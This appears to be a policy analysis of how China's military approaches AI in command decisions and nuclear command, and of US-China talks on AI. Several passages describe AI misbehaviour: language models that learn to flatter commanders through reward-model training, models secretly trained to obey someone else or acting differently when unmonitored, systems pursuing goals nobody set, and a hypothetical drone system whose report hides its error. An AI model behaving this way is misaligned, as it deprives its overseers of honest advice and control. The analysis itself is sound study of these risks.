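*作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* ("How command skills can meet the challenge of algorithms"), published on 3 December 2026, also recommends reaffirming and strengthening human wisdom in military decisions. It says that algorithms compute quickly, recognise patterns and process huge amounts of information, while humans understand complicated situations, grasp the nature of war, judge values and bear final responsibility. Better-educated commanders would probably ask better questions of their software. But they would also need enough information to judge its answers, because even the most experienced general could not tell from a ranked list that a brigade had lied about its vehicles.

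These articles are part of a long campaign. Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and found that 45 articles from 2018 explicitly gave a human commander the final say over AI-assisted operations, compared with 153 from 2025. Lim reads the repetition as an institutional commitment. However, articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, which accounts for most of the increase. Keyword counts cannot distinguish a considered argument from a stock phrase, and Lim presents them only as a measure of how often the newspaper frames the issue in a certain way.

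Kania gives some reason to doubt how firm the commitment is. In the debates after the Go program AlphaGo's victories in 2016, PLA thinkers seemed more pragmatic than their American and NATO counterparts. They looked for whatever mix of human and machine would win, and did not treat traditional human control as an absolute requirement.

### How a model learns to flatter

Developers usually finish training a language model by asking people to compare pairs of answers. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. This training introduces flattery, though nobody asks for it, because people's preferences are an imperfect guide to what is true.

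Suppose officers choose between pairs of AI answers about their own plans. In each pair, one answer is accurate and contradicts the officer's plan, and the other is false and supports it. Suppose also that officers pick the accurate answer 90 percent of the time when they can check the facts, but only 40 percent of the time when they cannot, because they like agreement and the false answer reads just as well. If they can check a share c of the pairs, they pick the accurate answer in 0.9c + 0.4(1 − c) of the comparisons, which is less than half when c is below 20 percent.

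The reward model turns these votes into scores. In the usual formula, an answer that wins a share p of the comparisons scores ln(p / (1 − p)) higher than its rival. If officers can check only a tenth of the answers, the accurate one wins 45 percent of the time and scores about 0.2 lower. Training pushes the language model towards whichever answer scores higher, so even this small gap can produce a model that flatters nearly every time. Developers limit this by penalizing the model for moving too far from its original version, but it still drifts towards flattery, only more slowly.

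Answers to military questions are especially hard to check. Although an officer can look up a missile's range, nobody can confirm whether a landing that never happened would have succeeded.

A model that rejects a false claim about algebra may still praise a bad plan, so a military that wanted to measure its risk would have to test its own software on military questions.

### What rank and fear could add

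Officers who fear their superiors would make worse raters. Suppose the plans in the comparisons are a general's, and the officers know that others may see their ratings. They now choose the accurate, unwelcome answer 70 percent of the time when they can check it and 20 percent when they cannot.

| Share of answers that officers can check | Accurate answer wins, ordinary officers | Accurate answer wins, frightened officers |
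|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 10% | 45% | 25% |

Frightened officers have to be able to check 60 percent of the answers before the accurate one wins a majority, compared with 20 percent for the other officers. These figures are invented, but fear should raise the threshold wherever contradicting a superior is dangerous. A model might also learn that ratings depend on who is asking, and become more agreeable when a message carries a general's name.

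Staff can produce the same result with an honest model. Suppose it gives an optimistic casualty estimate one time in five, by chance. If a nervous staff officer runs it five times and forwards the most welcome answer, that answer will be optimistic about 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The general sees only that answer and believes a neutral machine produced it.

In the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men*, Jonathan Kwik examines the causes of flattery in military AI assistants and proposes two kinds of remedy, better design and better training for users. A simple test could help with both. Staff give the model the same plan twice, saying once that the commander favours it and once that he opposes it. If the casualty estimate changes, the model is responding to the commander's view rather than the plan. Designers could also hide the commander's preference from the model and have the system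 keep every answer, so that a superior could see any answers the staff officer discarded.

These remedies work only if someone is willing to use them, because an officer who runs the test and finds that the software has been flattering a general must then tell the general.

### Automation bias

Unlike sycophancy, which is a fault in the model, automation bias is a user's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can occur even when the software is good. An officer who checks 50 recommendations and finds nothing wrong has learned that checking wastes time, and he will probably check the next one less carefully. Gallitelli warns against relying too heavily on the output of planning systems. The problem extends beyond China. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) makes a similar case about the Pentagon's rush to adopt language-model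 tools, citing research that they can weaken users' thinking and communication.

The two faults are worse together. If a commander and an independent adviser are each right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no decision, they are both right in 64 percent of cases and both wrong in 4 percent, so when they agree they are right 94 percent of the time (64 ÷ 68). The commander can reasonably treat their agreement as a sign that he should go ahead. If a model that always agrees replaces the adviser, the commander is still right only 80 percent of the time, but he may feel as confident as if it were 94. He would be better off with no adviser, because he would know that nobody had checked his judgement.

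A rule that a human must make the final decision does little about this. The commander still makes the decision and signs the order, but he doesn't hear the disagreement that might have made him reconsider.

### Speed and the "five incapables"

PLA officers still have strong reasons to want machine advice, and one is speed. A writer in *PLA Daily* said in 2021 that the decision cycle had shrunk from about three days in the Gulf War of 1991 to three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. By the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, drones could find and strike a target almost at once. The writer concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience had come to look dull and slow.

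The series exaggerates the change in command. A drone that finds and hits one vehicle has a much smaller job than a theatre commander who moves a fleet, and a military can speed up the first without speeding up the second. But commanders do face pressure to decide faster. If software cuts the other steps in a cycle from 60 minutes to two, a commander's ten minutes of thinking go from a seventh of the cycle to five-sixths, and everyone waiting for the order can see that the commander is the main source of delay. In July 2026, between the warning about sycophancy and the essay on uncertainty, *PLA Daily* ran *推动智能化指挥控制能力跃升* ("Achieving a leap in intelligent command and control"), which calls for command methods to match the new age.

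The PLA's low opinion of its own officers is another reason. In 2015 Chinese military leaders, including Xi, began to complain of the "five incapables" (五个不会). As Kania lists them, some commanders could not:

- judge the situation
- understand the intentions of higher authorities
- make operational decisions
- deploy troops
- deal with unexpected situations

Decision-support software seems able to help commanders assess the situation, draft decisions and work out deployments. It helps least in unexpected situations, where a model has little relevant training data and is most likely to be wrong. Using it to interpret superiors' intentions is also risky, because a model that is good at predicting what a superior wants can more easily flatter him.

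The "five incapables" are weaker evidence for replacing officers than they may seem. The slogan applied to "some" commanders and is more than ten years old. The PLA responded largely by training people. It held more realistic exercises against specialised opposing forces, tried to develop junior commanders' initiative, and changed the curriculum at the National Defense University. Kania notes that PLA commentaries still say the problem is not fully resolved, but thinks outsiders should not dismiss the progress.

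China is also turning to wargaming platforms, predictive models and algorithmic planning to make up for its officers' lack of combat experience, according to FPRI (2025), a study from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank.

### Would Xi prefer machines to his generals?

On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Five of the six members Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022 were now gone, which left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector. In August, Lim cited an estimate that permanent appointees held barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts and acting appointees held nearly half.

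Some analysts connect the purges with the PLA's interest in AI. In *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026, Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul used thousands of procurement requests to show that the PLA was building AI prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support. According to Lim, they concluded that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may want decision-support systems to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. In 2025, Nouwens had raised the possibility that, if corruption in the senior ranks continued, the leadership might seek AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal officers. Lim suggests that Xi may be betting on AI to offset the damage from his own system of control.

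There is strong evidence that China's leadership distrusts its generals and that the military is buying AI for command decisions, but much weaker evidence that the first led to the second. Armed forces that have not lost their top generals want the same software. The Dutch army, for instance, is developing a language model called DefGPT to help its operators in wartime, according to the Asser Institute. The Chinese programme also predates the latest purges. The CMC's Joint Staff Department was calling for AI in command decisions in 2016, almost ten years before Zhang and Liu fell. That call came soon after the complaints about the "five incapables", so a wish to help weak officers explains the programme's beginnings better than a wish to avoid disloyal ones. The purges may since have made the programme more urgent, but a procurement request for planning software looks much the same whether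 the buyer wants to assist a general or to bypass him.

Lim's main evidence against substitution is that *PLA Daily* almost never supports it. The newspaper defends human command in operational language more than 20 times as often as in the language of Party control, and it argues that only a person can bear responsibility for war. This shows what the institution is willing to say in public but reveals little about Xi's private preferences, since the newspaper would not publish a claim that he trusts software more than his generals. Still, it belongs to the commission that Xi chairs. If he wanted officers to get used to taking direction from machines, the newspaper would be an obvious place to promote the idea, but it has argued the opposite for eight years.

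The closest publicly known thing to an AI general is a research project. In *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, Chen described a "virtual commander" that leads simulated wars at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College. Its makers confined it to the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. They also modelled it on human commanders, including their weaknesses, so it would be an odd choice to replace officers who are criticised for their own weaknesses.

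If a leader turned to machines because he distrusted his officers, the machines would still depend on those officers' reports. Lim makes this point about readiness assessments, logistics data and personnel records. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report what the leadership wants to hear, and their reports then enter the software as facts. In new disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025, the CMC warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows that misreporting happens. *PLA Daily* mentioned fabricated data in six articles in 2025 and in 24 in the first half of 2026. It also discusses the quality of AI training data at length, but Lim found no article that connected the pressure to misreport with the data that military AI would use. The writers may not see the connection, or they may see it but be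 unable to print it because the purges are Xi's own.

Lim acknowledges that systems that work mainly from sensors are less exposed to misreporting by commanders. Satellite images can show how many vehicles are in a depot without relying on the brigade commander's report, but they can't show which engines will start. Xi would have fewer generals to worry about, but he would also have to trust the engineers who train the models and whoever decides how heavily losses count in the ranking.

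The purges could increase the PLA's reliance on AI even if Xi has no such preference. An acting commander three months into his post may not know whether he will keep it. If an operation fails after he followed the software's recommendation, he can point to that recommendation, but if he overruled it, investigators will ask why he thought he knew better. Following the software is therefore safer for him even when his own judgement is sound, and the records the system keeps make it safer still. *PLA Daily*'s insistence that commanders bear full responsibility could counteract this, but only if investigators punished officers as readily for accepting a machine's advice without checking it as for rejecting advice that turned out to be right.

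## Control by the Party and control of nuclear weapons

A commander who defers to his software to protect himself still answers to a superior, and every chain of command in the PLA ends with the Party. When Chinese officials ask for AI that is 可控 (controllable), it therefore matters who they think should control it. In *PLA Daily* articles, that person is usually a commander at a screen. Under the PLA's own rules, the Party has final authority, and a single leader holds that authority over nuclear weapons.

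### The Party's absolute command

In 1938 Mao Zedong set the principle that the Party must command the gun and never let the gun command the Party. The PLA calls this the Party's "absolute leadership" (绝对领导) and organises its units around it. A brigade has a political commissar equal in rank to its commander, and a Party committee makes the brigade's main decisions. Only the chairman of the CMC, currently Xi, can order the use of nuclear weapons under the "Chairman Responsibility System", according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

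Officers have occasionally defied the Party. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. A military court sent him to prison for five years, and the troops went in under other officers. Software that carries out every valid order would appeal to a leadership that has purged so many generals. But the Party could not use the threat of punishment to deter software from acting outside its orders.

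Such a failure would be a political problem even if it did little damage. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Joe Biden, then president, later said that Xi had not known the balloon was there, and that such ignorance is a great embarrassment for dictators. An armed drone could do far worse. For example, an unmanned Chinese boat near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims, could misclassify a Japanese coastguard cutter's turn as an attack and open fire. The Party would then have to defend an attack it never ordered or admit that it had lost control of a weapon, and Japan might not believe the admission.

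In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) observes that China treats AI's security risks as a matter of regime and Party security as well as international security. That gives the Party a reason, which most other governments lack, to worry about misbehaving AI. It also means that "control" includes protecting the regime and the Party, as well as the technical control an engineer would expect.

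### Three demands in one word

A Chinese official who asks for controllable military AI could want any of these:

- **Obedience to the chain of command.** The system carries out orders from people entitled to give them, and from nobody else.
- **Political reliability.** Its outputs stay within what the Party permits.
- **A human able to stop it.** Somebody with a working switch can interrupt it in time.

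Tsinghua's glossary includes the ability to stop a system in its definition of controllability, and obedience follows from the way the PLA is organised. The evidence for political reliability comes from China's 2023 civilian rules on generative AI, which require chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The RAND study of PLA journals found no discussion of politically reliable AI, so the claim that the military wants the same from its own systems is an inference. The military might get politically reliable systems without asking for them, because a company that adapts its public chatbot for a command post starts with a model it has already trained to avoid forbidden subjects.

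These demands can conflict. Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, the CMC has ordered an AI system directing 40 patrol drones to hold a line in the strait and block any warship until further notice. One night the system mistakes a ferry for a warship and sends six drones to block it. The colonel on duty sees the mistake and tries to stop the drones. If the system is designed to put obedience first, it keeps the drones in place, because a colonel cannot cancel a CMC order. If it is designed to put the human switch first, the drones stop, but the colonel has overruled the Party's highest military body.

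The same system writes the reports that go to Beijing. To make it politically reliable, its developers trained it never to contradict official statements. The foreign ministry has just announced that there are no civilian ships in the area, so the report calls the ferry "an unidentified vessel". The CMC could resolve the conflict by changing its order, but it has no reason to because the report doesn't mention a ferry.

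Giving more officers a switch to stop the drones makes the system safer but weakens the Party's command. If only one officer has a switch, and he has a 30 percent chance of noticing a mistake in time, the drones will usually carry on. With ten such officers, the chance that at least one notices is about 97 percent (1 − 0.7¹⁰), provided they notice independently. But if each officer also has a 2 percent chance of stopping the drones when Beijing wants them to continue, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A compromise would be to let an officer pause the drones for ten minutes while he asks his superiors. That would work if the drones were about to attack a ferry by mistake, but it would be less useful if they were defending against a missile that needs only two minutes to reach its target.

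The Party has long faced a conflict between political reliability and accurate advice. It has dealt with this by having Xinhua, the state news agency, publish one version of the news for the public and compile franker internal reports (内参) for officials. The PLA could likewise allow its own models to discuss topics that public chatbots cannot. But if it started from a civilian model, its engineers would have to train the model to stop avoiding those topics and then check that the training had worked, because a model that now answers questions about 1989 may still give evasive answers about whether people in Taiwan would resist an invasion.

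### Where AI could enter nuclear command

These conflicts are most severe with nuclear weapons. Planners must ensure that the weapons always fire on a valid order and never fire without one, but most measures that help with one goal make the other harder to achieve. For example, an extra lock prevents an unauthorised launch but may also block an authorised one.

China has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it planned to retaliate only after absorbing a nuclear strike, so a false warning was unlikely to cause a launch. This may be changing. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* cites a US Defense Department assessment that China is building early-warning sensors in space and on the ground that would let it fire back before incoming warheads land, a posture called launch on warning. If China launched on a false warning,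 it would be using nuclear weapons first, contrary to its promise.

AI could do some of the work at several points before the leader decides. In early warning, satellites detect the heat of rocket engines and radars track objects that rise above the horizon. Software has to distinguish missiles from fires, sunlight and civilian rockets. The Chinese experts in China Brief's review think the volume of data could overwhelm commanders, and that AI could give leaders more time by screening the data and telling real warnings from false ones. Some also expect AI to draft possible responses.

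In communications, AI could route an order around jammed or destroyed links and look for intruders in the network. But a false message would travel just as efficiently as a true one. Chinese analysts also worry about deepfakes (fabricated video or audio) of a country's leaders. An enemy or a third party could plant such a recording for another country's intelligence service to find and mistake for evidence of an attack. The Chinese military has particular reason to verify that an order comes from its leader, because it trains everyone to obey him.

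AI could match missiles to targets, update those assignments as targets move, and help find the other side's weapons. Chinese analysts have proposed using cheap underwater drones to watch the narrow passages that American missile submarines must use, and then to follow the submarines. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, found that Chinese analysts were studying how other powers might give missile launchers more autonomy.

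A person could still make the final decision in all of these cases, so a promise to keep a human in charge would still allow most uses of AI in nuclear command. Sources disagree about how far any country has gone. AI Frontiers argues that militaries are spending billions on AI but not on putting it into nuclear decisions, and that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand over such decisions. Yuan writes that nuclear-armed states are already integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. They can both be right, because a leader who would never let a machine decide may still use one to sort radar data. China Brief concedes that Beijing has been opaque about its own plans and that the views of Chinese experts therefore have limited predictive power.

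### Why a human in charge does not remove false warnings

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as the rocket engines of five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new satellites, and the ground radars had detected nothing.

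Petrov's case is the standard argument for keeping humans in charge, but he could doubt the warning because the evidence reached him in separate pieces. If software had merged it into a single line such as "attack, 96 percent", he would have had much less to reason with. Yuan's list of factors that could influence nuclear use includes whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure.

Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in 100,000. A satellite system and a radar system each detect 99 percent of attacks and give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their false alarms are independent, both will give one on the same day only once in a million days. Now suppose one AI model interprets the data from both systems, and a fault in the model makes the radar confirm one in five of the satellites' false alarms.

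| Warning | Chance that the attack is real, ordinary day | Chance that the attack is real, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One system alone | 1% | 50% |
| Both systems, independent faults | 91% | 99.9% |
| Both systems, shared faults | 5% | 83% |

In the crisis column, the chance of a real attack rises to one in 1,000 a day. If the two warning systems share faults, a leader who launched on a confirmed warning would be wrong about one time in six. He would probably believe he was almost never wrong, because both systems had agreed. The true error rate could be higher, since a crisis also brings missile tests, alerts and jamming that cause more false alarms.

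Nobody can accurately measure the shared faults in advance, because no country's early-warning system has ever recorded a nuclear attack. The shortage of data that hampers other military AI is therefore even worse for early warning, as one Chinese observer cited by China Brief warns.

The chairman also has very little time to decide. A missile from the American mainland takes about half an hour to reach China, and one from a submarine in the western Pacific may take half that. In that time the PLA has to detect the missile, assess it, and find and brief the chairman. This leaves him only a few minutes, which is too little time to ask how a neural network reached its conclusion.

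*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, from the Arms Control Association, an American organisation, deals with the time problem more directly. It recommends that nuclear powers move away from plans for prompt retaliation and discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block any AI action leading towards nuclear use. A state that can wait until warheads have landed doesn't need to trust its warning system as much. China used to be in that position, but its new sensors give it the option of retaliating before warheads land.

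### What Chinese experts say about escalation

Many Chinese defence experts fear that AI could make a war escalate too fast for anyone to stop, according to Bresnick's review of more than 50 Chinese articles on AI and future war. CSET's summary of his findings includes nuclear war among the outcomes the experts fear.

In 2021, analysts at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that an AI-enabled cyberattack might paralyse part of a nuclear force within minutes, before the victim could tell who was responsible. The victim might then feel pressure to use its weapons while it still could, especially if it planned to launch on warning. Other writers worry that terrorists or a third country could provoke two nuclear powers through "smart intrusions". Yuan found analysts who link the danger to the opacity of neural networks, which would leave each side unable to predict what the other's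 AI would do in a crisis.

Conventional weapons could have a similar effect. An essay in *PLA Daily* in July 2021 warned that drone swarms might get through air defences and destroy China's means of retaliation, and called the result "unilaterally assured destruction". But a Chinese journal had published the objection in 2020 that drones with ordinary explosives cannot break hardened silos, have a shorter range than missiles, and would struggle to find launchers hidden in mountain caves or submarines in a large ocean.

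Most of this writing concerns what American AI might do to Chinese forces, and much less of it concerns a Chinese system escaping Chinese control. The proposed remedies therefore address the American threat. According to China Brief, the writers recommend missiles that are more mobile and better at penetrating defences, networks with more spare links, and infrastructure that is harder to map. Alignment researchers would have little to contribute to any of these. The warnings can also justify a larger arsenal, because the claim that American AI threatens China's ability to retaliate is an argument for more missiles. The fear may still be sincere, and it gives both countries a reason to talk.

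### What Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) noted that their statement echoed a joint document that France, Britain and the United States had submitted to a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general who used to run the Pentagon's AI centre, took the agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in deciding whether to launch (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025).

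Xi probably gave up little by promising human control over nuclear launches. Only he can order a launch, and he had no wish to share that power. The promise is therefore more credible than many diplomatic promises, but it is weak evidence of concern about AI safety, since a leader who cared only about his own authority would have made it too.

The two leaders said nothing specific about early warning, communications or targeting, and they did not define human control. If Xi approved a launch after reading an AI-written summary for 30 seconds, a human would literally have controlled the decision. The leaders set no minimum time for the decision and did not require evidence that the AI had not processed. Neither country agreed to inspections. The commitment also did not cover cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command, or conventional strikes that the other side might mistake for the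 start of a nuclear war.

### Where the talks stand in late 2026

Little followed for more than a year. China raised AI as a possible area for cooperation when Donald Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported the following May that no further discussions had taken place. Later that month, the two presidents met in Beijing and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

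The dialogue took shape in September, when Xi visited Washington and both governments announced regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the sentences in which each government described these measures, which are nearly identical. The Chinese account added that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan points out that the arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification. She classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, and not as arms control.

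The most recent step goes beyond nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a human to be involved when a drone chooses a single target. The second would let the drone choose alone if somebody had approved the operation it belonged to. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The presidents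 plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

There are reasons not to expect much detail soon. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes a similar split between him and Xi at Shenzhen. The officials who have spoken for the talks, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, are responsible for economic policy. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An exchange about testing could help safety researchers in both countries, but it would not necessarily cover the PLA's own systems.

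Unofficial talks have gone into more detail. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua's CISS have brought together security experts from both countries since 2019. The experts found they needed parallel glossaries to know what each side meant by its terms, and Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) was still growing in January 2026. Two participants published proposals in September 2026, which AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants to ban AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control",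 so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Jiang also wants a military hotline, so that one side could quickly tell the other that an AI system had acted by accident. The Party's control over the PLA would make it hard to use the hotline quickly. Chinese officials refused American calls during the balloon incident, and the China scholar Carla Freeman explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have decided how to respond, which can take days. An AI incident might leave only minutes to respond. The CMC could authorise a duty officer in advance to say "this was not an attack, and we are investigating", but it would have to trust that officer to speak for China.

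Progress on AI may still be easier than progress on nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and that year's review conference for the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that there could now be more room for agreement on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than on either subject alone.

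### Whose correction counts

Alignment researchers call an AI system "corrigible" if it lets authorised people correct it or shut it down without trying to stop them. The Party has strong reasons to want corrigible systems too. It would also want to know whether a system behaves differently when it is not being monitored, and whether an engineer has secretly trained it to obey somebody else. The Party has long feared that soldiers would follow a general instead of the Party, and a model secretly trained to obey one general would raise the same fear. The methods for detecting such training would be much the same as those for detecting a hidden goal that nobody intended, so the Party's interests and those of alignment researchers overlap a good deal here.

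But corrigibility does not specify who the authorised people are. Developers could use the same training to make a model accept correction from a safety board, an elected government or Xi, and no test of corrigibility would show that one was a worse choice than another. An alignment specialist in a PLA programme might completely solve the technical problem without having any influence over who is authorised to correct the model.

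The difference is clearest in when a system should refuse an order. The Party would want a weapon to reject a forged order, or a launch order from anyone except the chairman. Those refusals depend on who gave the order, but many AI developers also train their models to refuse some requests because of their content, such as a request for help making a biological weapon, however senior the person who asks. A PLA system with a rule of that kind might refuse to fire on a crowd, and the Party would probably see this as insubordination like Xu Qinxian's.

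This conflict also arises in the United States. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Pentagon has pressed Anthropic to drop its requirement for human involvement in some military uses of its Claude models. In September 2026 a federal appeals court accepted the US government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic could at least refuse in public and ask the full court to rehear the case, whereas a Chinese company would be very unlikely to sue the CMC.

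Not all alignment researchers favour machines that can refuse orders. A model that evaluates orders by their content can make mistakes, and one that might not carry out a valid launch order would weaken the deterrence that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. Researchers who take this view would have the machine obey and leave refusal to people. That requires officers like Petrov at several points in the chain, who have their own evidence and are free to say that the system is wrong. The Party may find this harder to accept than a machine that can refuse orders, because it would have to tolerate the same independence in officers who command troops.

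## How far PLA writings consider AI that acts against its users' intentions

PLA authors write less about machines that might depart from their orders without anyone having planned it than about machines designed to refuse orders because of their content. Outside researchers disagree about how much less. Takagi read the theory articles in *PLA Daily* and concluded that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's dangers, including weapons that act against their operators' intentions. Wang and colleagues read newer and more technical material and found little about "uncontrolled AI agency".

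### What the RAND review covered

Wang and colleagues wanted to update earlier RAND research by describing the PLA's interests in 2024 and 2025. They built their list of 16 journals by snowballing, following leads from one relevant source to the next. Some belong to PLA institutions, and others, such as *Acta Automatica Sinica*, are general research journals in which PLA authors often publish. The team also reviewed journal articles from one college at the National University of Defense Technology and searched *PLA Daily* and state television by keyword. The more than 100 texts they collected include news and commentary. Where a journal did not put full articles online, they used abstracts or summaries.

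Most of the research reviewed is about helping weapons find and hit targets faster, but its writers also discuss problems. They want common standards of measurement across systems and more data collected in varied conditions. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that AI models cannot take responsibility, so their users must learn to ask suitable questions, understand the models' limits and settle who is accountable. To train personnel, others propose a standard AI course, a library of worked examples, and temporary postings to large civilian construction projects that use AI. The writers also list new weaknesses, including vulnerability to attacks on the power plants and computing centres that the software depends on, and the "information cocoons" that *PLA Daily* later blamed on sycophancy.

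An enemy or a poorly trained user causes most of these problems. A few, such as hallucinations, arise inside the model, but PLA writers treat them as mistakes. A model that makes a mistake is still working toward its assigned task, so the usual remedies are more data and better checking.

The team found relatively little about four subjects that foreign specialists often discuss: the spread of weapons of mass destruction, uncontrolled AI agency, political instability and escalation. The review does include some concern about escalation, quoting researchers at the National University of Defense Technology who warned that autonomous weapons would make "an individual hegemonic country", evidently the United States, more willing to intervene abroad. Their concern is about American AI, as it is in the Chinese writing on nuclear escalation.

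It is odder that PLA writings don't discuss politically reliable AI, because other Chinese government departments were writing rules against AI output that defames the PLA. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA may assume its systems are politically sound. If so, it may not be testing whether they are.

A sample of this size can easily miss a rare subject. If 2 percent of PLA writing on AI discussed systems that pursue goals of their own, a random sample of 100 texts would include no such writing about 13 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰), and only one or two examples about 54 percent of the time. The RAND sample was also not random. At the 2023 rate of about 370 a year, *PLA Daily* alone would have published nearly 600 articles on military theory in the 19 months that the review covers, far more than the team read from all its sources. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, the essay in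 which Rong and Hu ask outright whether people could control a powerful AGI, appeared in the middle of that period, in January 2025. "Little" fairly describes what the team found, but it does not mean that nobody in the PLA was thinking about the subject.

### Why Takagi found more

Takagi counted the articles *PLA Daily*'s theorists wrote about particular uses of AI in 2023: 40 on military decisions, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on influencing what people think, and 10 on tracking events on the battlefield. He gives no counts for the dangers but reports that many articles raised them. The theorists feared that unmanned weapons might escape control or strike first without anyone intending it, and that fighting might move faster than political leaders could decide. Some feared that an AI without ethics or empathy would kill indiscriminately, and wanted to keep a human in the loop.

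| Review | Texts from | Main material | On loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | 2020–2022 | Journal articles on barriers to military AI | Two of 20 entries on trust, both from legal articles |
| Takagi | 2023 | *PLA Daily* articles on military theory | Weapons that act against operators' intentions, unintended first strikes |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2024–July 2025 | Technical journals, with some news and commentary | Little on uncontrolled AI agency |

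Timing explains some of the difference. In 2023 ChatGPT was new, and theorists were speculating about what its successors might do in a war. By 2025 PLA units were installing DeepSeek's models and had more immediate problems to write about. But timing doesn't explain all of it, because *PLA Daily* has returned to the subject since.

The type of publication probably matters more. An engineer writing about drone formations takes an objective as given, such as keeping the drones 50 metres apart, and shows that an algorithm achieves it. Whether a commander would want that objective is outside the article's scope. A theorist writing for a newspaper's opinion page can ask what happens if machines stop following orders, without running an experiment. The researchers Bresnick reviewed wrote in journals, as did most of those RAND reviewed, and both reviews found little about control.

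The theorists differed in which prospects worried them. Takagi describes writers in *PLA Daily* who expected future AI to upgrade itself at high speed and fight with tactics that defy human common sense. They presented this as a new form of warfare that a first-class army should design before its rivals do, though an alignment researcher would read it as a description of a system nobody can supervise. Others wrote that AI could approach human intelligence but not surpass it until a "technological singularity" arrived, which would make the problem distant.

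### Three meanings of "loss of control"

The reviews also differ because "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) has no fixed meaning. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) confirms that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI. Chinese authors generally use it to mean the opposite of control, so any shortfall in control counts. The warning signs in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, include scheming, manipulation and deception by the AI system itself.

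Three quite different events can go by the same name:

- **A broken link.** The system works properly, but its operators' orders do not reach it.
- **A malfunction.** The orders arrive, but a faulty sensor or program makes the system do something else.
- **A goal its users did not set.** The orders arrive and everything works, but the system is pursuing something other than what they wanted.

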